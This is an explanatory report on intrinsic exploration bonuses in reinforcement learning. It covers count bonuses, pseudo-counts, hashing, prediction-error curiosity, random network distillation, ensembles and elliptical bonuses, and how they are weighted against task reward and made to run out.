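# Intrinsic rewards for exploration: what a novelty bonus must satisfy and how it is combined with the task reward

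## What an exploration bonus is and why agents need one

An exploration bonus is a reward that a reinforcement learning system gives itself for new or informative experience. Researchers also call it a novelty bonus or an intrinsic reward, in contrast to the extrinsic reward that the environment gives for the task. It helps in tasks where the extrinsic reward is so rare that the system would otherwise have almost nothing to learn from.

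Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The program gathers its own training data, so if it visits only a small part of its environment, it learns only about that part. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resulting trade-off: spending time on unfamiliar parts of the environment reduces immediate reward, but spending time on familiar parts can leave the program permanently with a poor policy.

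### Agents, returns and values

The agent is the learning program, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the environment is in some state, such as a position in a maze or a screen in a video game. The agent chooses an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, which can fix one action for each state or give each action a probability. Many tasks are divided into separate attempts called episodes. When one episode ends, the next starts afresh.

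The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 that is 19 steps ahead adds 0.83 to the return if γ = 0.99 and 0.14 if γ = 0.9. A value function gives the expected return from a state under a given policy, and an action-value function, Q, gives the same for a particular action in that state. These estimates let an agent credit an early action for a reward that arrives many steps later.

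Work on exploration bonuses often uses two standard algorithms, DQN (deep Q-network) and PPO (proximal policy optimization). DQN trains a neural network to estimate action values and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. PPO adjusts the policy directly, making actions more probable if they led to better returns than expected. It also limits how much each update can change the policy. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, sorts most algorithms into these two families, value estimation and policy adjustment. Both learn from differences in reward.

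### A task that random action does not solve

For example, an agent might start at the entrance to a row of 20 rooms. At the entrance and in every room, it chooses between two doors. One leads to the next room, and the other ends the episode and sends the agent back to the entrance. The correct door varies from room to room, and the agent does not know in advance which one it is. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering room 20 and no other reward.

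An agent that picks doors at random has a 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576, chance of making 20 right choices in a row. After 100,000 attempts, it has only a 9% chance of having entered room 20.

The agent learns nothing about the doors from its failed attempts. Q-learning, the method underneath DQN, moves its estimate for an action towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. If all estimates start at zero and every reward is zero, every target is also zero, so the estimates don't change even after 100,000 failures. PPO does no better, because every episode has returned 0 and none is more worth repeating than the others. After the first success, basic Q-learning raises only the estimate for the last door in room 19, and the agent has to get back to room 19 by luck before any of that credit reaches room 18.

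More randomness does not help. Amin and colleagues use Sebastian Thrun's 1992 distinction between undirected exploration, which relies on random actions, and directed exploration, which uses what the agent has recorded to steer it towards less-visited states. In the corridor, the agent reaches room 1 in half of its attempts and room 10 in about one in a thousand, so it could tell from its record that room 10 is rarely visited long before it finds the reward in room 20.

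### The total reward

An exploration bonus turns that record into reward. The agent trains on a sum:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

*MIMEx* (2023), which derives a bonus from a model that predicts masked inputs, gives the rule in this form. The extrinsic reward defines the task. The designer of the learning algorithm must take it as given and adds the intrinsic reward. The bonus weight β converts units of novelty into units of task reward. Some papers use other letters, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a time index to the weight so that it can shrink during training.

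In the corridor, the extrinsic term is 0 everywhere except on entry to room 20. Suppose the intrinsic term is a simple count bonus, 1/√n for the nth arrival in a room, and β is 0.1. The first arrival in room 1 then adds 0.1 to the total reward. By the time an agent choosing at random has entered room 1 a hundred times, another arrival there adds 0.01. The agent has entered room 2 about fifty times and room 5 about six times, so another arrival adds 0.014 in room 2 and 0.04 in room 5. A wrong door ends the episode, so the agent gets no further bonus in that attempt. The right door in each room therefore leads to more total reward than the wrong one, and the agent's estimates for the two doors begin to differ before it has received any task reward.

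As the agent gets better at reaching room 5, the bonus there falls, and the rooms beyond it then offer the largest bonuses in the corridor. An ideal learner that never repeats a door it knows to be wrong would fail at most 20 times before entering room 20. Real algorithms need many more attempts because they update their estimates gradually, but the number of attempts no longer has to double with each added room.

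The bonus weight β matters most late in training. After 10,000 visits to every room, a full pass through the corridor with β = 0.1 earns a bonus of 0.02, against a task reward of 1. With β = 10, the bonus would be 2, twice the task reward. A heavy bonus does little harm in this corridor, because seeking new rooms also leads the agent toward the task reward. If the corridor had a wing of side rooms that lead nowhere, the same weight could keep the agent in the wing.

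The formula is attractive because algorithms such as DQN or PPO can train on the summed reward without modification. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, bases his account on the idea that the learning processes work the same way whether a reward signal is intrinsic or extrinsic, so what remains is to define a mechanism that generates the signal.

Designers can also train an agent on the intrinsic reward alone. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) distinguishes such methods from those that add the intrinsic reward to the task reward. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead distinguishes rewards for learning about the environment, which include novelty bonuses, from rewards for mastering new skills.

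### Where the idea came from

Barto describes Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM, which directed its search with hand-written rules for what counts as interesting, as an early relative of intrinsic reward. The version with a learned reward starts with Jürgen Schmidhuber, who dates his first design to 1990 (Schmidhuber, 2010). In that design, a neural network predicted what the environment would do next, and the agent received intrinsic reward in proportion to the network's errors. As the network improved, the errors and the reward fell, and the agent moved on to parts of the environment that the network could not yet predict.

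A year later, Schmidhuber described a flaw in his own design. Where the environment is random, the agent keeps collecting reward for prediction errors that learning cannot remove. Later papers illustrate this problem with a television that shows noise. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) therefore rewarded the agent for the change in the estimated reliability of its predictions, and added this term to the external reward without a separate weight. He tested the system in an artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random. Its prediction error on the non-random reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. The test measured how good the world model became, and provides little evidence of how fast such an agent would solve a task.

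Richard Sutton arrived at an exploration bonus while working on agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. In his *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, the agent receives a bonus of ε√n for an action it last tried n steps ago, where ε is a small constant. The bonus was meant to help the agent detect changes in its environment. In one experiment, agents learned a long route through a small maze, and after 3,000 steps Sutton opened a shortcut. Of the three systems he compared, only the one with the bonus found it. Before the shortcut opened, that system had earned slightly less reward because it kept retesting actions that had already proved poor. Sutton pointed out that in a maze that never changed, it would eventually do worse than the same system without the bonus. Barto cites this work under 1991, while Dayan and Sejnowski,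 in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, credit exploration bonuses to a 1990 paper by Sutton.

Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) gave the sum of two rewards its familiar form in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent acted in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey that cried out only if the room was dark, the music was on and the bell rang. When the light or sound changed, the agent received an intrinsic reward equal to a constant, corresponding to β, times one minus the probability that its model had given the change. The learning update added this to the extrinsic reward. They found that the agent switched the light on and off many times, received less reward each time, and moved on to harder events. It still used the light switch afterwards, as a step towards making the monkey cry out.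 *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) credits this group with the total-reward approach and writes it with an explicit weight that the user sets.

### Two requirements

The formula is useful only if the bonus meets two conditions. Authors word these conditions differently, but this report calls them computability and exhaustibility.

Computability means that the system can calculate the bonus at every step from what it observes, with a reasonable amount of computation for the given state space. Ideally, an agent would weigh every action by what it would earn and what it would reveal, given all it knows so far, but Dayan and Sejnowski note that finding this Bayesian balance is generally intractable. They treat exploration bonuses as part of an approximation to it. In the corridor, 20 counters are enough. In a video game, almost no screen repeats exactly, so every counter stays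 near 1 and the designer needs a substitute, such as a pseudo-count or random network distillation, which uses the prediction error of a trained network.

The phrase "from what it observes" also matters in the definition. If all 20 rooms looked the same, a counter of what the agent sees would record reaching room 15 as another visit to room 1. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) identifies this problem in two current bonuses. Both score novelty on the raw observation, but when the agent sees only part of its environment, novelty depends on the history that led to that observation.

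Exhaustibility means that the bonus an agent can still collect shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes familiar with the environment. The total it collects over time may still grow without limit. Under the count bonus, for example, N arrivals in one room yield a total of about 2√N before weighting, but the millionth arrival yields only 0.001. If no future step can yield a bonus greater than b, the discounted sum of future bonuses is at most b/(1 − γ), or 100b when γ is 0.99. As b approaches zero, differences between policies come to depend only on the task reward.

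Sources disagree about whether the bonus should fade as the agent learns. Chentanez and colleagues write that the intrinsic reward "diminishes" as the agent's skill and predictions improve, and they rely on this to make the agent move on. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* states that a bonus that persists causes excessive exploration of what the agent already understands and may pull the final policy away from the best one. Yuan, however, lists "vanishing" rewards among the drawbacks of existing methods, because they stop providing an incentive to explore.

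The disagreement is largely about timing. If the corridor bonus fell to zero after ten visits to each room, the agent could have nothing to guide it at room 8, and Yuan's complaint would be fair. The bonus for a place should fall because the agent has learned that place, and should remain for places it has not learned. Even then, *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* points out that past bonuses persist in the estimate of Q, so a room can keep looking attractive until the agent returns and corrects the estimate.

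Some bonuses are designed to grow back after they shrink. Sutton's grows back over time, which makes sense in a maze whose walls may move but reduces the agent's reward if they stay put. Episodic bonuses measure novelty only within the current episode and reset at the start of the next. Meeting the two conditions also doesn't guarantee useful exploration. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) constructs a case in which a count bonus favours keeping a varied display running over an inspection that would give the agent information about its world.

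The designer of such a reward has to choose a signal that the system can compute and that runs out. The designer also has to decide how to add it to the task reward, including its weight, any schedule for changing the weight, and whether the addition changes which policy is best. Finally, the designer needs a way to tell whether the agent is farming the bonus, which means collecting it repeatedly without making progress on the task. In the corridor, the designer could check the highest room reached. Farming is harder to detect in a task with no such marker, because an agent that is exploring well and one that is farming can both show a steady intrinsic reward and a task reward of zero.

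## Choosing a bonus that can be computed

A table of visit counts, like the one for the corridor, is exact and takes little computation, and researchers have proved how well an agent can learn with it. Most other bonuses estimate how familiar a state is in settings where observations rarely repeat, such as video or text.

### Visit counts and optimism

A count bonus is β/√n for an action that the agent has tried n times in a given state. The average of n independent observations typically differs from the true value by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the bonus shrinks at the same rate as the likely error in the agent's estimate. Halving that error takes four times as many observations. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) justifies this form with Chernoff bounds, which limit the probability that an average is far from its true value.

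Researchers call this approach "optimism in the face of uncertainty". Suppose an agent chooses between two slot machines. Machine A has paid 0.5 on average over 100 plays, and machine B has paid 0.4 over 4 plays. With β = 1, A scores 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and B scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the agent plays B. If B is the better machine, its average rises and the agent stays with it. If B's average remains at 0.4, its score falls to 0.6, level with A's, once it has been played 25 times in total, and the agent starts playing A again.

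Most tasks have many states, and the value of an action depends on where it leads. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended the idea to this case with an algorithm called MBIE-EB. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. For each pair of state and action, MBIE-EB stores the number of tries n, the average reward R̂, and the frequency T̂ with which each next state followed. It then solves this equation for all pairs at once and takes the action with the highest Q̃:

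Q̃(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max Q̃(s′,a′) + β/√n(s,a)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Because the equation includes the bonus, a rarely tried door in room 15 also raises the value of every door on the way to it.

Strehl and Littman proved a guarantee for environments with finitely many states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the best possible value at all but a limited number of steps. Their proof shows that, with a large enough β, Q̃ almost certainly never falls below the true best value. An agent that chooses the action with the highest Q̃ is then either doing nearly as well as possible or likely to reach a pair it has rarely tried. Each visit to such a pair adds to its count, so the agent can make only a limited number of these visits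 before it has tried every pair many times. The steps where the policy falls short of the guarantee can come at any time, since an agent may take a very long time to reach some part of its environment.

An algorithm with this kind of guarantee is called "probably approximately correct" for Markov decision processes, or PAC-MDP. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) explains that the number of bad steps must stay below a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). For the count-based methods of the 1990s, Amin and colleagues list only experiments, mostly in grid worlds, but they list PAC bounds for many of the methods from 2002 onwards.

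The guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. Without constants and logarithms, Strehl and Littman's bound is |S|²|A| / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For the corridor, with 20 places to choose a door, two doors, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this gives about 10^18 steps. The bound covers the worst possible environment, and a real agent would need far fewer. The proof also requires

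β = (1/(1 − γ)) × √(ln(2|S||A|m/δ)/2)

where m is the number of tries after which the algorithm stops updating its record of a pair. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, β is about 267, in a task whose only reward is 1. Experiments on video games have used weights such as 0.01 and 0.05. The theory therefore supports the shape of the bonus much more than it supports the weights in common use.

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, examined a bonus that shrinks faster, β/(1 + n), where n includes imaginary visits that represent the agent's prior beliefs. They compared their agent with the intractable Bayesian ideal, which keeps a probability for every possible version of its environment and maximises the reward it expects over a fixed number of steps, H. They proved that with β = 2H² their agent comes within ε of that ideal on all but about |S||A|H⁶/ε² steps, ignoring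 a logarithmic factor.

Kolter and Ng also proved that no algorithm can be PAC-MDP if its bonus stays below β/n^p for some p greater than 1/2, as a 1/n bonus does. Their counterexample has two slot machines. One pays a random amount, and the other pays a known amount slightly below the first machine's average. If the random machine pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, the typical error of its average after n plays is 0.5/√n. A bonus of 1/√n is always twice that error, but a bonus of 1/n is smaller than the error from the fifth play onwards. After a run of bad luck, an agent with the 1/n bonus can abandon the better machine for good. A designer who needs the agent to find the best policy eventually should use 1/√n. A 1/n bonus makes sense if the agent has limited time and the designer trusts the prior.

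### Why exact counts fail on images and text

Exact counts are useful only when states repeat. A passage of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^94 possible forms, so the same passage rarely occurs twice. Game screens rarely repeat either, so an agent that counted them would receive a bonus of β at almost every step. A constant bonus makes no state more attractive than another, but it favours long episodes, so it could teach the agent to put off finishing the task.

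The guarantee also depends on solving the equation for Q̃ over every state at each step, which is impossible with so many states. *#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft et al., 2016) points out two consequences for agents based on neural networks. The bonus spreads to earlier decisions slowly, through repeated experience, whereas MBIE-EB spreads it immediately. The agent also has to visit a new state before it can receive the bonus for it, so it still needs some random exploration at the start. The bonuses below replace the table of counts but don't preserve the guarantee.

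### Pseudo-counts from a density model

A pseudo-count is an estimate of how often the agent has seen a state, based on a model that generalises between similar states. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method. It uses a density model, which learns from past observations and assigns a probability to any new one. When the agent observes a state, the program records the model's probability for it, ρ, then trains the model on that state once and records the new probability, ρ′. The probability hardly changes if the state is familiar, but increases by a large proportion if it is unfamiliar.

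To turn the two probabilities into a count, suppose that the model behaves like a table with N visits to this state out of n in total. Before the new observation, the probability is the share of visits so far, and the new observation adds one to both numbers:

ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

The first equation gives n = N/ρ. Putting this into the second gives ρ′(N/ρ + 1) = N + 1, which rearranges to N(ρ′ − ρ)/ρ = 1 − ρ′. The pseudo-count is therefore

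N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

When the model is an exact table of frequencies, the formula returns the true count. If a state has appeared 3 times in 10 observations, then ρ = 0.3 and ρ′ = 4/11. The numerator is 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.191, the denominator is 4/11 − 0.3 = 0.0636, and the result is 3. A model that generalises can also give a positive count to a state that the agent has never seen. If a new screen resembles earlier ones, the model might give ρ = 0.02 and ρ′ = 0.03, and the formula then returns 1.94. The formula fails if training on a state lowers the probability that the model assigns to it, because the count becomes negative.

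Bellemare and colleagues used the bonus 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the state's pseudo-count and the added 0.01 keeps the bonus finite when N is 0. A state with a pseudo-count of 0 gets a bonus of 0.5, and one with a pseudo-count of 100 gets 0.005. The system stores one density model, which it evaluates twice and trains once at each step. They chose a simple pixel-level model because it learns very fast.

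The estimate was tested in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken alternated between waiting and walking upwards, for 250,000 frames each. The pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen was almost zero the first time and grew roughly in line with the real number of crossings. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers and their ratio was wrong, but they ranked the two places correctly. Because the scale of pseudo-counts depends on the density model, a bonus weight that suits one model may not suit another.

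In 2016, pseudo-counts greatly improved results on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with 24 rooms on its first level and very few rewards. Most published agents had scored close to zero. The agent with pseudo-counts consistently reached 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points by 100 million.

A density model of pixels treats any unusual arrangement of pixels as new, whether or not it matters for the task. Bellemare and colleagues also note that their density model learned much faster than the network that estimates action values. The bonus for a place can therefore shrink before the agent has learned how to get back there. A more accurate image model would measure similarity better but would require more computation at every step.

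### Hashing

Hashing groups similar states into buckets so that the program can count visits to each bucket. Tang and colleagues used SimHash, which multiplies the state vector by a fixed random matrix with k rows and keeps only the signs of the results, producing a k-bit code. The program adds one to the count n for that code and gives a bonus of β/√n. Because the matrix is fixed, the hash needs no training.

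The number of bits determines how finely the method separates states. Each row of the matrix gives two states different bits with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Two states 1 degree apart therefore have an 84% chance of sharing a 32-bit code, but a 24% chance of sharing a 256-bit code. The agent receives no bonus for new places if there are too few bits, and counts states that never repeat if there are too many. Tang and colleagues used 32 bits for control tasks, including simulated robots, and 256 for raw game screens.

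Computing a 256-bit code from a screen of 52 × 52 pixels takes only about 700,000 multiplications per step. The table of counts can grow without limit, so Tang and colleagues replaced it with six arrays of about a million counters each. Each code has one counter in every array, and the program uses the smallest of the six as the code's count. Different codes may share a counter, which can only make that counter too high, so the smallest is the best estimate.

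Raw pixels are a poor measure of similarity, because a small but important object changes few of them. Tang and colleagues therefore tried two ways of processing the screen before hashing. One divided it into square cells and recorded the average colour of each. The other used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. In Montezuma's Revenge, their 2016 agents scored 0 with raw pixels, 75 with the autoencoder and 238 with the cells, compared with 3,439 for the pseudo-count agent in their comparison. In Frostbite, raw pixels were enough to raise the score from 2,869 to 4,683. In Solaris, the cells lowered the score from 2,758 to 1,201, so a representation that helps in one game may hurt in another.

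A learned code can also change for a familiar screen as the autoencoder trains, and the agent then treats the screen as new. Tang and colleagues limited this by updating the autoencoder slowly and shortening its codes. They counted states alone and found no significant gain from counting each action separately, possibly because the policy was random enough to try most actions anyway. *CDE* (2025) applies SimHash outside games, to a language model's internal representation of a prompt and its answer.

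### Errors in predicting what happens next

A system can also measure novelty by a model's error in predicting the next observation, which doesn't require estimating a count. Schmidhuber's 1990 design used this error as the bonus.

Predicting every pixel is difficult, and it has the same problem as the noisy television. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. They instead predict a short description of the next observation that omits details such as the leaves.

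The system trains three networks together. An encoder turns each observation into a vector of 288 numbers, φ(s). An inverse model receives the vectors for two successive observations and predicts which action the agent took between them. This task trains the encoder to keep information that reveals the effects of actions, and gives it no reason to keep the rest. A forward model then predicts the next vector from the current vector and the action. The bonus is half the squared distance between the predicted and the actual vector, multiplied by a weight:

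intrinsic reward = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the forward model's prediction, and η plays the role of the bonus weight β. At each step, the system encodes two observations and makes one forward prediction. It must also train all three networks on the experience it collects, but it needs no memory of individual states.

Pathak and colleagues wanted the description to include both what the agent can control and what can affect the agent, such as another driver's car. The inverse model clearly encourages the encoder to include the effects of the agent's own actions. It provides less incentive to include the other car, which may carry little information about the action the agent has just taken, so the encoder could leave out something dangerous. The encoder makes the opposite error when the agent's own actions have random results. It keeps those results because they help the inverse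 model, but the forward model can never predict them.

In 2017 experiments, an agent trained on this bonus without any task reward got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It then explored later levels faster than an agent that started from scratch.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) replaces prediction of the future with a much simpler problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two networks. The target network starts with random weights that never change. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output. At each step, the program does the following:

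1. It passes the new observation x to the target network, which produces a vector f(x).
2. It passes the same observation to the predictor, which produces f̂(x).
3. It pays the squared distance ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖² as the bonus.
4. It later trains the predictor on a sample of the observations collected, so that the distance shrinks for these and for similar observations.

The target's output has no useful meaning. It only gives the predictor something to learn separately for each kind of observation, so the remaining error indicates how much practice the predictor has had with that kind. Burda and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros plus varying numbers of examples of another digit. The error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose.

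Using two networks also avoids some prediction errors that don't indicate novelty. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little training data, randomness in the value being predicted, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best solution. Only the first indicates novelty. In RND, the value being predicted is a fixed function of the observation, and the predictor can have enough capacity to represent it, so neither randomness nor an inadequate model need cause errors. Training can still fail to reduce the error.

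The bonus would also disappear, even for places the agent has never seen, if the predictor learned to copy the target perfectly everywhere. The digit experiment suggests that ordinary training doesn't generalise that far, but it covers only one small dataset, and a different pair of networks may generalise more or less.

RND takes little compute because it needs no model of the environment's behaviour and no record of earlier states. The bonus requires only a forward pass through small networks, which can process many observations at once. Burda and colleagues ran 128 copies of each game in parallel. They trained the predictor on only a quarter of the experience, because otherwise the bonus would have shrunk faster as they added copies.

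Their 2018 experiments compared RND with an otherwise similar agent whose predictor had to predict random features of the next observation, and with PPO without a bonus. These are the final average scores in three of the six games:

| Game | RND | Next-observation error | PPO without a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 |

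The agent with the next-observation bonus did worse than plain PPO in Montezuma's Revenge because it kept moving between two rooms, where randomly repeated actions made the next screen unpredictable. In Gravitar and Solaris, all three agents scored about the same, and in Pitfall! none of them found a positive reward. RND scored above the human average of 4,753 in Montezuma's Revenge, but it trained on almost 2 billion frames, about 20 times as many as the 2016 pseudo-count agent.

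RND gives a larger bonus to observations that are rare in its training data. These include dangerous situations, which are rare partly because they are hard to survive. Burda and colleagues saw agents jump back and forth over a moving skull once the agents had collected the rewards they knew how to get. The bonus also failed to encourage long-term plans. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to save two of its four keys for the last two doors and forgo the immediate reward for using them earlier, which RND agents rarely learned to do.

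Another weakness of RND is that its error doesn't correspond to a particular number of visits. Two states the agent has seen equally often can have different errors, because the networks' random starting weights happen to fit one better than the other. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to correct such inconsistencies by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution and calculating the bonus from statistics of the results. This makes it possible to analyse how the bonus shrinks, but the analysis assumes that different states have independent distributions, which is not quite true when one neural network produces them all.

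### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same task from different random starting points. The bonus is the variance of their predictions. The models should agree where they have seen plenty of data, but where they have seen little, their predictions still depend on their starting points.

Disagreement between models is a useful bonus when outcomes are random. Suppose that a door leads to the left or the right with equal probability, coded as 0 and 1. A single model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 however often the agent opens the door. Five such models also learn to predict values near 0.5, so the variance between their predictions approaches zero. Disagreement therefore reflects epistemic uncertainty, which more data removes, and is largely unaffected by the randomness that remains.

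An ensemble of five models needs about five times as much memory and computation as one model, because the system has to store and train all of them. Designers can reduce this by letting the models share most of their layers, but then the models also share mistakes. If they all generalise in the same wrong way, their predictions agree about a place that none of them has learned, and the agent receives no bonus for going there. Models that learn slowly can cause the opposite error, since their predictions may still differ for a familiar but complicated place, and the agent then receives a bonus for returning to it.

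Burda and colleagues show that RND is closely related to an ensemble. They build on Osband and colleagues (2018), in which each ensemble member is the sum of a fixed random function and a trained one. If the correct answer is always zero, the trained function has to cancel the random one, which is the same problem as copying it with the sign reversed. Each number in RND's output then acts as one member of an ensemble with shared layers, and the prediction error estimates the ensemble's variance. On this view, RND is a low-compute ensemble that estimates uncertainty about a constant, whereas an ensemble of forward models would estimate uncertainty about how the environment behaves.

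### Elliptical bonuses on learned features

Elliptical bonuses extend counting to states described by a list of features. They measure how much of the agent's experience points in the same direction as a state's feature vector, rather than how often the agent has seen that state. In linear Markov decision processes, rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that theoretical work on these processes replaces counts with confidence sets in feature space.

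If φ is the feature vector of the current state and action, the bonus is

β × √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ = λI + the sum of φφᵀ over past experience

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that makes Λ invertible at the start. The quantity under the square root is a leverage score, which statisticians use to find data points that are unlike the rest. The bonus is called "elliptical" because the feature vectors that receive the same bonus form an ellipsoid.

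Ordinary counts are a special case. If each state has its own feature, which is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, then Λ has λ + n on its diagonal for a state with n visits, and the bonus is β/√(λ + n). With general features, visiting one state also lowers the bonus of other states whose features overlap with its own. For example, suppose λ = β = 1 and the agent has seen only the vector (1, 0), 99 times. The bonus is then 0.1 for (1, 0), 1 for (0, 1), and 0.80 for (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with (1, 0).

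The system stores the inverse of Λ, which has d × d entries for d features. A standard formula updates it after each observation in time proportional to d². With 288 features, as in the encoder of Pathak and colleagues, the matrix has about 83,000 entries. With 4,096 features, a plausible size for a language model's internal vectors, it has 16.8 million. Designers often reduce the number of features first, for example with a random projection.

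How well the bonus works depends on the features. Features that include an irrelevant detail give the agent a bonus for varying it, and features that omit an important one make different situations look the same. A new combination of familiar features can also earn little bonus, even if it has a new effect. The theoretical guarantees assume fixed features that describe the environment correctly. When a network keeps learning its features, the old sum in Λ no longer matches the new vectors, so the designer has to recompute it or freeze the network. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* notes that researchers have also studied exploration with more general kinds of function, but that those methods, unlike bonus-based ones, are not computationally efficient.

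### The ideal that cannot be computed

These bonuses are all substitutes for the ideal measure, which is how much the agent learns from an observation. Information gain defines this precisely. The agent assigns a probability to each possible model of its environment and updates these probabilities after an observation. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

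The calculation is easy with two models. Suppose each starts with a probability of 0.5, and the agent observes something that has a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. The updated probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the information gain is 0.53 bits. If the observation had been equally probable under both models, the gain would have been zero, however small that probability was.

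The most general version includes every environment that a computer program could simulate. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) studied agents that seek knowledge in this sense and showed, according to Bellemare and colleagues, that maximising the sum of all future information gains leads to optimal behaviour, while maximising only the next gain does not. Information gain is well defined in this setting, but no computer can calculate it exactly. The agent would have to work out how well each of infinitely many programs fits its observations, and no general method can determine whether a given program will ever produce an output.

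Even for a single large neural network, exact information gain is usually intractable. Bellemare and colleagues approximate it by the prediction gain, ln ρ′ − ln ρ, which uses the same two probabilities as the pseudo-count N. They prove that, for a suitable mixture of density models, the information gain is no greater than the prediction gain, which is no greater than 1/N. For the state seen 3 times in 10, the prediction gain is 0.19, below the 1/N limit of 0.33. A bonus based on immediate information gain therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/n in the tabular case, and by Kolter and Ng's theorem it explores too little to be PAC-MDP. This is a reason to use 1/√N even when the aim is to gain information.

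A closer approximation to information gain doesn't always produce a better agent. Tang and colleagues compared SimHash with VIME, a method that approximates information gain using a network with uncertain weights. VIME did better at making a simulated cheetah run, SimHash did better on a task that combined swimming with gathering objects, and the two were about equal at driving a car out of a valley.

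### Choosing by observation and budget

The Atari scores from 2016 and 2018 cannot be used to rank these bonuses, because the researchers used different learning algorithms and very different amounts of training. A designer can narrow the choice more reliably by considering what the agent observes, how much computation is available, and which errors would be most harmful in the task.

| What the agent observes | Budget | Bonus to try first | What the system stores | What can look new by mistake |
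|---|---|---|---|---|
| A limited set of states that repeat | Very low | Visit counts | One counter per state or per state and action | States that are new but irrelevant |
| Short lists of measurements, such as joint angles | Low | Hash counts | A random matrix and a table of counters | Tiny differences, if the code is too long |
| Fixed features from an existing model, including one for text | Low to moderate, depending on the number of features | Elliptical bonus | A d × d matrix | Variation in irrelevant features |
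| Images from many parallel copies of the environment | Moderate | RND | One fixed and one trained network | Rare or dangerous situations |
| Images with background movement that the agent cannot affect | Moderate | Forward-prediction error in learned features | An encoder, an inverse model and a forward model | Random results of the agent's own actions |
| Images, with a good density model available | Moderate to high | Pseudo-counts | A density model | Unusual arrangements of pixels |
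| Any observations with random outcomes that a model can learn to predict on average | High | Ensemble disagreement | Several forward models | Familiar places that the models learn slowly |

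## Checking that the bonus runs out

A novelty bonus can run out in two senses. The bonus for one more visit can fall towards zero, or the total that the agent can ever collect can be limited. Limiting the total is stricter, because it forces the bonus for each further visit to eventually become negligible.

The count bonus 1/√n meets only the weaker condition. The table shows its unweighted value for visits to a single state and compares its total with the totals of two bonuses that shrink faster.

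| Visits | Latest payment, 1/√n | Total, 1/√n | Total, 1/n | Total, first visit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 198.5 | 9.8 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,998.5 | 14.4 | 1 |

The current size of the bonus determines how much it can still distort the agent's choices. Suppose the bonus is β/√n on the nth visit to a state, with β = 0.1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99. If an agent keeps returning to a state it has visited 10,000 times, the discounted sum of its future bonuses there is at most 0.1. The undiscounted sum keeps growing, but this does little harm if it grows slowly enough. Over the first 10,000 visits, the bonus averages about 0.02 before scaling by β, and the average keeps falling with further visits.

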